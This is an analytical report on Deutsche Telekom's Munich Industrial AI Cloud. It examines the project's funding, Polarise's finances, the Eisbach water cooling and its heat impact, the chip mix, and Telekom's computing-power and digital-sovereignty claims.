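This seems to be correct as a statement about who paid for construction. None of the companies has reported a government grant, and the ministers in Berlin offered praise and better conditions for data centres in general. Wildberger promised a draft data-centre strategy by the end of the year, which would help Telekom's competitors just as much.

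The word "purely" is harder to defend, because the German state owns more than a quarter of Telekom. If Telekom pays €500 million, the federal government and its bank KfW indirectly bear roughly €140 million of that as shareholders. The state doesn't control the company, so they did not decide to spend the money, but they will share in any profit or loss.

Public money also comes in through customers. Telekom and SAP designed part of their offer for public institutions, and the publicly funded language-model project SOOFI was among the first large users. Buying computing time is not a subsidy if the customer pays a normal price and other suppliers have a fair chance to bid, but taxpayers still provide part of the data centre's income. Telekom has not said how large that part is. If it is large, the Industrial AI Cloud is weaker evidence that private industry wants this kind of service.

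### Polarise, the company in the middle

Polarise, the partner responsible for the site, is the youngest of the partners. Former executives of Northern Data, a German cryptocurrency-mining company that later moved into AI computing, founded it in 2024. Chief executive Michel Boutouil and technology chief Nicolas Kremer had also founded Bitvisor, a holding company with roots in crypto that backs Polarise. According to BeBeez's *DDN signs deal with European AI data center hopeful Polarise* (2025), Polarise had raised about €14 million by July 2025, mainly from a property fund in Luxembourg.

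A month after Telekom announced its industrial cloud, Polarise had no data centre in operation. Its first, a 3,800-square-metre site at Oslo's Gardermoen airport, opened later in 2025, so Polarise must have been planning the Munich conversion before it had finished one anywhere. The company cites 15 years of experience, which can only refer to its staff's earlier work. Crypto mining is reasonable preparation in some ways, because it also involves running thousands of hot chips day and night in buildings with a lot of power. But an hour's outage that loses a miner only a little income could make an industrial customer miss a deadline.

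In January 2026 Macquarie (2026), an Australian financial group, announced that it would lend Polarise up to €117 million for the work in Munich and for further projects in Europe. That was about eight times what Polarise had raised by the previous summer. Macquarie paid out the first money three weeks after the terms were outlined. *Supporting the buildout of an AI-sovereign Europe* describes the loan as senior debt, meaning that Macquarie gets its money back before other creditors if Polarise runs into trouble. It also says that buying GPUs was planned for later stages, which is consistent with Polarise not having paid for Telekom's chips.

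Twenty days after the data centre opened, the listed investment company SWI Stoneweg Icona agreed to buy a majority stake in Polarise, according to SWI Group's *Euronext Amsterdam listed SWI Stoneweg Icona Group moves into AI compute* (2026). The deal included €100 million of new equity and valued Polarise at €0.5 billion. SWI promised another €1 billion for new sites.

The purchase never went through. In August 2026 Polarise announced that the two companies had turned the planned stake into a loan of up to a "high double-digit" million euro amount, meaning less than €100 million. SWI Group (2026) said both sides had agreed not to complete the original deal, but gave no reason. It also announced that it would develop its own AI cloud. This was a serious change for Polarise because, unlike equity, a loan has to be paid back even if a new data centre opens late or stays half empty.

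This matters to Telekom, which depends on Polarise for the building. If Polarise became insolvent, its lenders would have good reason to keep the site running because it has a paying customer. Large customers often negotiate the right to take over a failing supplier's lease and equipment. It is not publicly known whether T-Systems has such a right.

In July 2025 Polarise said it had secured four sites in Germany with a combined capacity of well over 100 megawatts. In November 2026 it promised around 150 megawatts of new capacity in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia by the end of 2028, which it put at about ten times the capacity of the Tucherpark. Munich was still its only German site in operation at the time.

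The most ambitious project is in Amberg, Bavaria, where Polarise wants to convert a former shortwave radio station into a data centre. Techzine's *Polarise considers 30 megawatt AI data center in sovereignty push* reported a first stage of 30 megawatts by mid-2027 and up to 120 megawatts later. Startbase has since put the first stage at 65 megawatts. Even 30 megawatts is more than Munich will have after its expansion. Polarise will have to fund the project without the €1 billion that SWI had promised.

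At the time of the Berlin event, Boutouil said, "We cannot wait for the EU Gigafactories" (Polarise, November 2025). Nine months later, Polarise (2026) said it intended to join a consortium bidding to build one.

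## Mid-2025 to February 2026: converting an underground bank data centre

A bank had already built much of what Polarise needed in Munich's Tucherpark, which lies between the river Isar and the Englischer Garten, the city's largest central park. The architect Sep Ruf planned it in 1967 as an office park for the Bayerische Vereinsbank, which had run out of room in the city centre, according to *Tucherpark* (2021), a paper by Munich's planning department, the Referat für Stadtplanung und Bauordnung. The bank's successor, HypoVereinsbank (HVB), sold the 14-hectare site to Commerz Real and Hines at the end of 2019 for about €1 billion (Brühl, Krass and colleagues, Süddeutsche Zeitung, 2025) and stayed on as a tenant.

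HVB's underground data centre there dates from 1991, and the bank used it until June 2024. Commerz Real says it has 10,700 square metres on six basement levels. Brühl and colleagues also counted six, while heise online, whose reporter visited at the opening, wrote "more than five". Hirschfeld puts the servers 30 metres below ground. If that is the depth of the lowest level, each level is about five metres high, which is plausible for computer rooms that also have to hold cables, pipes and air ducts.

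The plan was for four computer rooms on two of the levels, and Abolhassan gave the final server area as 3,000 square metres, less than a third of the total space. Power limits the number of servers, since about 170 AI racks at 60 kilowatts each would use up 10 megawatts. Transformers, batteries and pumps need some of the remaining space, but some of it must have been free, because Telekom later found another floor for its expansion.

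### Fitting out the basement

Neither Telekom nor Polarise has published a construction schedule, but they have described the main steps. Workers first gutted the old data centre but kept its concrete shell. The bank's cables and air conditioning were meant for ordinary racks and would have been of little use for AI servers.

Polarise then had to bring in much more power per rack. In a data centre like this, electricity usually arrives at 10,000 volts or more and passes through transformers. Batteries supply power for the first seconds of an outage, until diesel generators start. The companies haven't described the equipment in Munich.

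Munich's utility, Stadtwerke München, told Brühl and colleagues that it could in principle supply enough electricity for a new data centre. It would not comment on Telekom's project, and said that whether new power lines were needed depended on the location and requirements. Published figures for the site's power differ partly because they refer to different stages. The first stage has 12 megawatts, Commerz Real expected a gradual rise to 15, and heise online estimated a total of 15 to 20 for supply and cooling.

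Abolhassan (2026), in *Germanys first AI factory for manufacturing*, says about 250 truckloads of equipment went into the data centre "through narrow tunnels". Three months earlier he had expected about 150, and he did not explain the difference. The old entrance was a tunnel under the Eisbach. Commerz Real says a new above-ground entrance, with a driveway for trucks and some offices, will replace it. The new entrance was probably not ready at the opening, because a Deutsche Telekom photograph from that day shows its executives "in the tunnel to the AI factory". It will be useful later, when the operators have to replace thousands of outdated chips.

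Most of the 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable connects the GPUs to each other. Four connections link the site to the outside world. Schindera gives their capacity as "400 GB" each, which presumably means 400 gigabits per second. At that rate, the four together could transfer 100 terabytes, a large collection of factory data, in just over eight minutes, though most customers' own connections would be much slower.

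Schindera also said in November 2025 that Agile Robots' H10-W robot would install the server racks, and that the company's robots were helping to lay the cables. Telekom did not report in February how much of this work the robots had done. Abolhassan thanked more than 80 colleagues and outside workers for the construction. The only robot he mentioned at the site was a humanoid that pressed the start button at the opening ceremony.

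### From the chip to the stream

The companies haven't published a plan of the cooling system either. Nvidia's DGX B200 servers are air-cooled, however, and the usual arrangement for such servers next to a stream works like this:

1. A block of metal on each GPU absorbs its heat, and fans blow air across the metal.
2. The hot air passes over pipes filled with cool water. The water takes up the heat, and the cooled air flows back to the servers.
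3. Pumps send the warmed water to a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates with stream water on the other side. Heat passes through the plates, but the two kinds of water never mix, so mud and leaves stay out of the pipes near the servers.
4. The stream water returns to the Eisbach a few degrees warmer.

The Eisbach is well suited to cooling the data centre because an existing weir, a low dam, keeps the water behind it deep enough for the intake to work when the stream is low. HVB cooled its computers in the same way. *Wie der neue Tucherpark wird* (Job, 2026), a report for Munich's Abendzeitung, says that underground pipes carried Eisbach water to the data centre then and still do.

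Cooling with stream water saves electricity because pumps use much less power than chillers, the large refrigeration machines in many data centres. Operators measure this efficiency with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. Abolhassan gives a PUE of 1.2 for Munich and 1.5 for the industry average. If the site draws 12 megawatts, a PUE of 1.2 leaves 10 megawatts for computing, while 1.5 would leave 8. He doesn't say whether 1.2 is measured or a design target. A mostly empty data centre often has a higher PUE than its target because some pumps, fans and lights have to run anyway.

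The stream can't do all the cooling. Rauch and Meister (2026), managers at Commerz Real and Hines, wrote a few days before the opening that the Eisbach would provide part of it. The city also occasionally drains the stream to clean it, as it did in autumn 2025. On those days the data centre must get rid of its heat another way, most likely with chillers.

### What the heat does to the Eisbach

Twelve megawatts of heat will warm almost three cubic metres of water by one degree Celsius every second. If the Eisbach carried five cubic metres a second past the site and absorbed all the heat, it would warm by about 0.6 degrees, or by almost one degree at 20 megawatts. Twice the flow would halve both figures. These are only examples, since neither the flow at the intake nor the share of heat that goes into the stream is public.

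A rise of half a degree is probably harmless in winter. In a hot summer, though, the stream is already warm and holds less oxygen, so even a small rise can harm fish that need cold water. The Eisbach looks like a canal here, with concrete walls that are protected as part of Ruf's design. About 14 species of fish live in it, according to *Änderung des Flächennutzungsplanes mit integrierter Landschaftsplanung und Bebauungsplan mit Grünordnung Nr. 2189* (2023), a paper on the redevelopment by the planning department, the Referat für Stadtplanung und Bauordnung. The department wanted to replace some of the concrete with more natural banks, which would help the fish.

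German operators need a water permit to return cooling water to a stream, which normally limits the water's temperature. The limits for the Tucherpark do not appear to be public. Under guidance from the Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt, Bavaria's environment agency, officials should review an existing discharge when its permit comes up for renewal or substantial change. They can then restrict operations or require an extra cooler for the outflow. There were good reasons for a review, because an AI data centre probably gives off more heat than the bank's did and the expansion to 20 megawatts will add to it. It is not publicly known whether one took place.

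Groundwater is a risk to the building as well as an environmental issue. According to the 2023 paper, even the first basement level of the Tucherpark's buildings reaches into the groundwater, and experts were still examining the condition of the waterproofing. The paper covers the whole park and does not assess the data centre separately. Polarise or the owners presumably checked the walls before electronics worth hundreds of millions of euros were installed.

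### Heating flats that nobody has built yet

The flats above the data centre had not yet been built when Job toured the site in February 2026. Hirschfeld's article first says that the servers heat these flats, but later says, correctly, that they will do so once renovations are complete. The owners plan about 600 flats in the Tucherpark, including some 30 in three small buildings directly over the servers. They intend to build them in a second phase, and 400 of the 600 still lacked planning permission.

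Even the refurbished offices were running late. On 30 January 2026, Rauch and the Hines manager Christian Meister wrote that the first would be ready that year, but four days later Meister told Job that he expected the first commercial buildings in early 2027. At the opening, Telekom said that the waste heat would supply the district "in the future".

The plan makes technical sense. Air-cooled servers usually produce water at about 30 degrees, which is too cool for most radiators, so heat pumps would have to warm it further, using more electricity. Servers drawing 12 megawatts all year would give off about 105 gigawatt-hours of heat. The owners' buildings had about 137,000 square metres of floor space in 2021. If each square metre needed 100 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, which is typical of older offices, the whole park would use about 14 gigawatt-hours, or an eighth of the servers' heat.

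Meister's claim that the heat would also be enough for parts of the neighbouring Lehel district is therefore believable, though this would require new pipes. By the same calculation, heating the Tucherpark would do little to protect the Eisbach, because most of the heat would still have to go elsewhere, especially in summer, when the flats need hardly any and the fish are most at risk.

Job also says a power station planned at the weir would use the data centre's heat. Rauch and Meister call it a hydropower plant, which is more plausible at a weir, and list it alongside solar panels and heat pumps. Its electricity could help run the heat pumps but would meet little of the servers' demand. Ten cubic metres of water a second falling two metres would yield roughly 160 kilowatts, a little over 1% of the site's 12 megawatts. Rauch and Meister say the whole system would "ideally" be almost carbon-neutral.

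Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, requires most data centres that start operating in July 2026 or later to reuse at least 10% of their energy. The Munich centre opened five months before that deadline, so the law gave the companies little reason to hurry to reuse its energy.

### What "100% renewable" means

Kühn says the data centre runs entirely on renewable energy. Abolhassan says more precisely that all Telekom data centres, including Munich's, have "sourced" 100% renewable energy since 2021, which describes what the company buys. The electricity itself comes from the public grid, which relies partly on gas and coal on windless winter nights.

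Companies usually back such a claim with certificates called guarantees of origin. The owner of a wind farm or hydropower plant receives one for each megawatt-hour generated and can sell it separately from the electricity. The operator of a data centre that uses 100,000 megawatt-hours in a year can call that electricity renewable once it or its supplier has bought and cancelled 100,000 certificates. Buying them does little to reduce emissions if they come from a plant that would have run anyway, as may be the case with an old hydropower plant in Norway. A long-term contract that helps to finance a new wind farm does more to reduce emissions.

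Telekom hasn't said which method it uses in Munich, and it is unclear who buys the electricity, since Polarise operates the power supply. From 2027, the Energy Efficiency Act requires data centres of this size to cover all their consumption with renewable electricity, on the same annual accounting basis, so Telekom is at most slightly ahead of this requirement.

### Was it built in six months?

The known dates are:

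- June 2024: HVB moves out.
- June 2025: Telekom and Nvidia announce the industrial cloud.
- Mid-2025, probably August: conversion work begins.
- October 2025: Polarise signs the lease.
- 4 November 2025: the partners officially present the Munich project.
- 4 February 2026: the data centre opens.

In November 2025 Schindera promised "From idea to launch in six months". This is wrong, because Telekom had presented the idea in June, almost eight months before the opening. In the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales' *Gigantische KI-Fabrik eröffnet in München* (2026), the Bavarian digital minister, Fabian Mehring, praised an even shorter time of three months from announcement to opening. His dates are correct, but the builders had started long before the announcement.

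Kühn said Telekom and its partners built the data centre "over the past six months", which puts the start in early August 2025. That roughly fits heise online's report that the conversion began in mid-2025. *Polarise AI Hub MUC*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, also gives August, but that date may just be six months counted back from Telekom's statement.

An August start would mean work began about two months before Polarise signed the lease. That isn't unusual if the parties already had a preliminary agreement. The owners might also have stripped out the bank's old equipment as part of redeveloping the park. If they did so before August, the conversion took longer than Telekom says.

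The claim that the work was finished in six months is harder to accept. heise online reported from the opening that customers had already rented the first servers but that the four rooms were "far from being fully completed". Kühn's statement that customers were using over a third of the capacity is consistent with this, because that much could fit into two of the four rooms. So the partners had the first part of the data centre working for customers about six months after construction began, which is still quick, but they did not finish a site for 10,000 GPUs in that time. Telekom hasn't said when it installed the last of them.

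### Why an old basement saved time

The redevelopment above ground suggests how long a new building might have taken. Commerz Real and Hines bought the site in 2019. The planning department asked the city council to start the formal planning process in July 2023, and in early 2026 the owners still lacked permission for most of the flats. The whole Tucherpark is a protected architectural ensemble and lies in a landscape protection area, where any new structure needs a permit. Polarise mostly worked inside an existing basement, whereas a company digging a new six-level one there would have faced the same procedures and then a deep excavation in wet gravel and clay.

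The electricity connection probably saved at least as much time. In some parts of Germany, companies wait years for a connection of ten megawatts or more. HVB's data centre already had a connection, as well as pipes to the Eisbach. Nobody has published the size of the old connection or how much Polarise had to enlarge it, so the time saved is hard to measure. Boutouil, the head of Polarise, says the data centre came "years before comparable projects" elsewhere in Germany. He has an interest in saying so, but given the usual delays he may well be right.

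Other companies could copy the method if they can find a building with a strong power connection, some means of cooling, and floors that can bear AI racks, which can weigh more than a tonne each. Old data centres of banks and insurers are good candidates, because many of these firms have moved their computing to the cloud, but most of the buildings are small by AI standards. At Munich's rate of 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, a gigafactory with 100,000 GPUs would need 120 megawatts, or ten basements like this one. Ten separate basements would also be much worse than one big hall for training a single large model, because the links between them are slower.

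Polarise's next big project in Bavaria also reuses an existing site, a former radio station in Amberg. A shortwave transmitter needs a lot of electricity, so the site is likely to have a good grid connection, but it was never a data centre. Polarise will probably have to build much more there than it did in Munich, where the bank left computer rooms and a working supply of cooling water.

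## The installed chips and what the capacity figures mean

Telekom filled the bank's old computer rooms with two kinds of Nvidia server. Their chips differ in speed by a factor of up to 20, depending on the job, so the total of 10,000 GPUs is only a rough measure of the site's computing power.

The DGX B200 is the server for large AI models. Each of its eight B200 chips has 180 gigabytes of fast memory, and the server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, according to Nvidia. A chip can only run a model quickly if the parameters are in fast memory. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single B200 chip.

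The same model would need two of the other chips, the RTX PRO 6000, which have 96 gigabytes of memory each according to NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025). Unlike the B200, the RTX PRO has 188 circuits for ray tracing, the calculation of how light bounces around a scene. That makes it good at drawing a realistic digital twin of a factory or producing artificial camera images to train a robot. It can also run smaller AI models. Nvidia lists industrial AI, 3D graphics and scientific computing among the main uses of RTX PRO servers.

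Telekom has not said how many of each chip it bought. Schindera gives only a combined total of more than a thousand servers, which is consistent with 1,250 servers of eight chips each. The power supply limits the possible mix. At full load, a DGX B200 needs about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. An RTX PRO needs 0.6 kilowatts, according to HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Full Specs*, plus a share of its server's consumption. If the first stage has about 10 megawatts for computing, it could run 10,000 chips at full load only if no more than about 3,400 were B200s. The number of B200s could be nearer 5,000 if Telekom assumes that the servers will rarely all run at full load at once, and higher still if heise online's larger estimate of the site's power is right. An even split is a reasonable guess for rough calculations.

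### Fast inside the server, slower outside

A B200 can send 900 gigabytes a second to the other chips in its server, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*. It uses NVLink, Nvidia's own type of connection. Its network port, which connects it to chips in other servers, carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, one-eighteenth as much. Engineers who train a large model therefore try to keep the parts that exchange the most data inside one server. The ports work with either InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, or Ethernet, the type used in offices. Telekom hasn't said which it chose.

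RTX PRO servers have no NVLink. The eight chips in Nvidia's version can exchange up to 800 gigabytes a second in total, compared with 14,400 in a DGX B200, so RTX PRO servers are better suited to jobs that fit on one chip or a few.

The site's connection to the outside world is slower still. Its four fibre links together carry as much as the network ports of just four B200s. A customer with a lot of data will want to copy it to Munich once and leave it there. The data centre has about 20 petabytes of storage for this, or about 2 terabytes per GPU. Abolhassan (2025) says in *We are building Europe’s most modern AI factory* that this is enough for over 4 million HD films. The text for training a language model would take up a small part of the storage, but video from factory cameras or detailed simulation results could fill it much faster.

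### Why one chip has many speeds

FLOPS, the usual unit of computing speed, stands for floating-point operations per second. Each operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. A teraFLOPS is a trillion operations a second, a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS, and an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS.

The speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. A number stored in 64 bits (ones and zeros) has about 16 significant decimal digits, compared with about seven in 32 bits and about three in 16 bits. Eight bits allow at most 256 different values, and four bits only 16.

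Chips multiply short numbers faster than long ones because, as in multiplication by hand, there are fewer digits to multiply. Long multiplication of two 16-digit numbers takes 256 single-digit multiplications, while two three-digit numbers take only nine. Circuits for short numbers can also be much smaller, so more of them fit on a chip, and each memory read fetches more numbers. The largest jump in speed, between 32 and 16 bits, comes from tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and which Nvidia designed mainly for low precision.

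AI models work well with imprecise numbers because each result is a sum of many products, and small rounding errors largely cancel out. Developers usually train models with 16 or 8 bits per number and often run them with 8 or 4. Crash simulations are more sensitive to rounding errors, which can build up because each step calculates the state of the car from the previous result. Engineers often use 64 bits for such work.

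The table shows the highest theoretical speeds. The B200 figures come from Nvidia and match those Lockwood lists. The 16- and 8-bit figures for the RTX PRO are based on the assumption that its speed halves whenever the number of bits doubles, as the B200's does in this range.

| Precision | One B200 (teraFLOPS) | One RTX PRO (teraFLOPS) | 10,000 B200s (exaFLOPS) | 5,000 of each (exaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
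| 64-bit | 37 | 1.8 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 32-bit | 75 | 120 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16-bit | 2,250 | about 500 | 22.5 | about 14 |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | about 1,000 | 45 | about 28 |
| 4-bit | 9,000 | about 2,000 | 90 | about 55 |

Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high for the lower precisions. Those apply to "sparse" models, in which half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. Most models aren't built that way, so the table uses the "dense" figures.

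The first two rows matter as much to industrial customers as the last three. The RTX PRO is faster than the B200 at 32-bit precision but 20 times slower at 64-bit, so a firm whose simulation needs 64-bit precision should ask for B200s. The B300s that Telekom added later won't help it much, because each reaches only a little over 1 teraFLOPS at 64-bit precision.

### Where 0.5 exaFLOPS could come from

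Telekom puts the computing power of the Munich data centre at 0.5 exaFLOPS, or "up to" 0.5 in Kühn's announcement of the opening. Kühn, Schindera and Abolhassan don't say which numerical precision the figure refers to. Across 10,000 GPUs, it works out to 50 teraFLOPS per chip, about one-ninetieth of what a B200 can do at 8-bit precision.

No mix of 10,000 chips produces 0.5 exaFLOPS at any precision in the table. At 64 bits, 10,000 B200s would reach only 0.37 exaFLOPS, and replacing any of them with RTX PROs would lower the total. At 32 bits, 10,000 B200s would reach 0.75 exaFLOPS, and replacing any of them would raise it. At 16 bits or fewer, the total for any mix is at least ten times too high.

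Three explanations remain for the 0.5 exaFLOPS figure. Telekom may have taken a 32-bit figure and reduced it because real programs run well below the theoretical maximum. With 5,000 chips of each kind, 0.5 exaFLOPS would be about half of the maximum, which is believable. Alternatively, Telekom may have counted only some of the chips, since about 6,700 B200s would supply 0.5 exaFLOPS at 32 bits. Or someone may have rounded the 64-bit figure up generously, but then nearly all the chips would have to be B200s, which is unlikely given the power supply.

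T-Systems' product page equates the GPUs with 2.3 million standard desktop computers, which also points to high precision. If the comparison uses the same 0.5 exaFLOPS, each desktop would do about 217 billion operations a second, roughly what an ordinary desktop processor can manage at 32 or 64 bits. This is weak evidence, because desktops vary a lot.

heise online described the 0.5 exaFLOPS as computing power "for AI algorithms", which is the least likely meaning. About 14 DGX B200 servers could deliver that at 8 bits. The odd result is that Telekom's headline figure greatly undersells its own data centre for the work it advertises most.

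### Could 450 million people chat at once?

According to Kühn, 0.5 exaFLOPS is enough for the EU's entire population of 450 million to talk to a chatbot at the same time. Telekom has not published the calculation, but a rough version is simple:

1. Shared among 450 million people, 0.5 exaFLOPS gives each of them about 1.1 billion operations a second.
2. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it uses every parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token.
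3. At 1.1 billion operations a second, one token takes three minutes.
4. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so each person would get one word every four minutes.

A 20-word sentence would take 80 minutes. The model size here is the one Deutsche Telekom (2025) gives for SOOFI, the language model it was hired to provide the computers for. The same release gives 7 billion parameters for Teuken7B, the older model that SOOFI is meant to replace. A model that small would write faster, and so would either model if the chips worked at 8 bits:

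| Computing speed assumed | Words per minute for each person, 100 billion parameters | Words per minute for each person, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 exaFLOPS, as stated | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 28 exaFLOPS (8-bit, 5,000 of each chip) | 14 | 200 |
| 45 exaFLOPS (8-bit, 10,000 B200s) | 23 | 320 |

Most people read 200 to 250 words a minute, so the claim is close to true only if the model is small and every chip runs at its theoretical maximum. Chips rarely get near that maximum when generating text, because they sit idle much of the time while parameters load from memory. SemiAnalysis describes this as the usual limit in this kind of work.

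Memory is a second problem, which faster arithmetic can't solve. With 450 million people on 10,000 chips, each chip would serve 45,000 conversations. On a B200, the larger model would take up 100 of the 180 gigabytes, leaving less than 2 megabytes for each conversation. A model of this size typically needs 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes per token, so each conversation would have room for perhaps a dozen words, including the user's question. An RTX PRO couldn't hold the model at 8 bits.

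Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which can make them several times faster than the table shows. It would help even more if people didn't all use the chatbot at the same time. If everyone in the EU asked for ten answers of 200 words a day, that would average about 1.4 words a minute per person. The chips could deliver that with the larger model at a tenth of their maximum 8-bit speed, provided people spread their questions evenly over day and night. In practice, people would ask far more in the afternoon than at four in the morning, and the chips would also have to process the questions. Still, a data centre this size could run a chatbot that everyone in the EU uses now and then, at least with an efficient model, but not one that they all use at once.

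### Fifty percent more than what?

In a November 2025 release, Schindera put the increase in Germany's AI computing power at around 50%. Bavaria's premier, Söder, repeated the figure at the opening and called it "a quantum leap", according to Deutsche Telekom. None of Telekom's statements gives the baseline, so the claim can only be tested by trying several possible baselines.

The 50% increase doesn't hold if the baseline is every AI data centre in Germany. Bitkom's *Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2025) puts their combined power at 530 megawatts, so Munich's first 12 megawatts would add a little over 2%. New chips do more computing per watt than old ones, but Munich's would have to do about 20 times as much per watt as the rest of the country's to increase computing capacity by 50%.

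The claim is much more plausible when Munich is compared with a list of Germany's main AI supercomputers. In *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland*, Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025) expressed the capacity of several of these machines as a number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell. The six existing German machines in their table add up to about 27,000 H100s. They give Munich a maximum of about 25,000, which assumes that all its GPUs are B200s, and note that the mix is unclear. That would be an increase of 93%. With 5,000 B200s and 5,000 RTX PROs, Munich would be equivalent to about 14,000 to 15,000 H100s, depending on how the RTX PRO is rated, and the increase would be 51 to 56%.

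Telekom may well have arrived at its number this way, or the match may be a coincidence. Either way, the list is a selection, and all six machines serve mainly research. It leaves out the GPUs that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out from their German data centres.

The European supercomputer JUPITER in Jülich, near Cologne, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, nearly nine-tenths of the 27,000. It went into service in September 2025, two months before Schindera's release. Abolhassan nevertheless called the Munich project "Europe's largest AI factory". T-Systems' *Ready to scale AI smarter?* (2025) claimed only the largest number of GPUs "in the private sector", which could be true of Germany but is far from true of the world.

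JUPITER's figures also show how misleading a speed can be when its precision isn't given. Nvidia credits the machine with 1 exaFLOPS at 64 bits and up to 90 for AI. EuroHPC JU (2025) gives up to 80 at 8 bits for sparse models. Slides published by ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, give 40 at 8 bits, which is consistent with EuroHPC's figure because the speed for dense models is half that for sparse ones. All of these figures can be correct. If Munich's chips were split evenly between the two types, it would have about a fifth of JUPITER's speed at 64 bits and about 70% at 8 bits.

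The 50% may instead come from comparing Telekom's 0.5 exaFLOPS with JUPITER's best-known figure, 1 exaFLOPS. That comparison would be meaningless, because JUPITER's figure is for 64-bit numbers and Munich's can't be. No published source confirms or rules out this explanation.

heise online worded the claim differently. It reported that, according to Telekom, Munich would provide around 50% of the AI performance that could then be "booked" in Germany. T-Systems similarly refers to "available" capacity. This is a more useful measure for a manufacturer, which can't simply rent JUPITER by the hour, since researchers have to apply for most of its computing time. But without JUPITER, the other five machines on Fox and colleagues' list are worth only about 3,400 H100s, and Munich would add several times that. For 50% to be right, the starting point would have to include a lot of commercial capacity,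 and no public count of it exists.

The increase in German capacity didn't arrive all at once. T-Systems says capacity rose by 50% "almost overnight" with the launch in February 2026, but heise online gave that figure for the finished data centre, and the site was still unfinished when it opened.

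## February 2026: the opening and the case for digital sovereignty

heise online reported that Höttges, Söder and Klingbeil, who is both vice chancellor and finance minister, spoke at the opening on 4 February 2026. Managers from Siemens, SAP and Nvidia praised the project in statements. Höttges said Telekom was "proving here that Europe can do AI".

Kühn reports that Klingbeil said the government's investment plan needed both public and private money. Klingbeil said the government had created the conditions for public investment, and the data centre had convinced him that private investment was picking up too. He added that technological leadership had to be at the core of Germany's future business model, and that the project helped innovative companies and strengthened digital sovereignty.

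One data centre is weak evidence of a recovery in private investment. The public money Klingbeil meant presumably includes the €500 billion infrastructure fund that parliament made possible in 2025, which is 500 times the cost of the Munich project. Telekom bought the leading technology from Nvidia, a Californian company, so Germany will gain technological leadership only if Telekom's customers use it to make better machines than their competitors do.

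The claim about sovereignty, which politicians had made from the start, is harder to judge. In June 2025, Merz called the plan "a significant step" for Germany's digital sovereignty. According to the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Digitales, its minister, Mehring, said that companies in Bavaria could develop AI securely and with sovereignty. But the day after the opening, deutschland.de, a website that the German Foreign Office supports, published *Quantum leap in German AI*, which questioned how independent the data centre made Germany.

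### Who controls what

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, noted in *Kriterien für Souveräne Clouds* (2023) that people use "digital sovereignty" in several senses. The claim of sovereignty is easier to test if one looks at who controls each layer of the service.

| Layer | What Munich provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Location of data | Storage and computing in Munich; Telekom says the data never leave Germany | Someone abroad with the right password could still open a file |
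| Law | German operators under German and EU law | American courts may have some power over Telekom through its US business |
| Operation | T-Systems runs the cloud and Polarise the hardware; Telekom promises European staff | Hard faults may need Nvidia's help |
| Software | SAP and Siemens programs; customers can also bring their own | Drivers, basic tools and the scheduler come from Nvidia |
| Chips | GPUs that are already in the building | One American company designs them all |
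| Supply | No independent source | Factories in Taiwan, raw materials from China, export rules made in Washington |

The Munich data centre's case for digital sovereignty is strongest in the layers that matter for daily operation and weakest in those that matter over several years, as chips break or become outdated.

Having T-Systems as the operator protects customers more than the German location, which features heavily in the advertising but achieves little by itself. Suppose a pump manufacturer stores its designs on an American company's servers in Frankfurt. The files are in Germany, but an administrator in Seattle may be able to open them, and the provider's head office can close the account. In Munich, T-Systems controls both the account and administrator access to the files.

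T-Systems (2026) also advertises the cloud as "sovereign and compliant" with the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Complying with these laws does not distinguish the Munich cloud from an American one. Any cloud company that handles Europeans' personal data, including Amazon, has to comply with the GDPR, and compliance with the AI Act depends mostly on what a customer builds.

### What if Nvidia stopped supplying?

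Every GPU needs firmware (the built-in software that starts it) and a driver, which lets the server's operating system use it. Programs use the GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its driver, but most of CUDA and the firmware are closed, so T-Systems can't fix faults in that code itself.

Telekom also builds its service on paid Nvidia software. Its launch material lists CUDA-X, Omniverse and Nvidia AI Enterprise, a package of tools for building and running AI models. Even the scheduler, Run:ai, belongs to Nvidia, which bought its developer in 2024. Nvidia's list price for AI Enterprise has been about $4,500 per GPU a year, which would come to $45 million a year for 10,000 GPUs. Telekom is unlikely to pay that much, because Nvidia includes the software with some servers and large customers get discounts, but it still faces a recurring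 bill at prices Nvidia sets.

Suppose the US government banned American companies from doing any business with Telekom. The effects would arrive in stages:

1. On the first day, the chips would go on working. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and T-Systems could disconnect the site from any outside service.
2. Over the following weeks, security updates would stop. Anyone who discovered a new hole in the driver could use it to attack the servers, and T-Systems would have to work around it.
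3. Over months, broken chips would use up the stock of spares. Meta reported 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. At that rate Munich would have about 600 a year, although a restart fixes some of them.
4. Within a few years, competitors with newer chips could do the same work much more cheaply.

This dependence is serious, but much milder than a customer's dependence on a hyperscaler, which could end the service on the first day. The fear has some basis. In 2025, Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to a Microsoft e-mail account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never stopped its services to the court itself.

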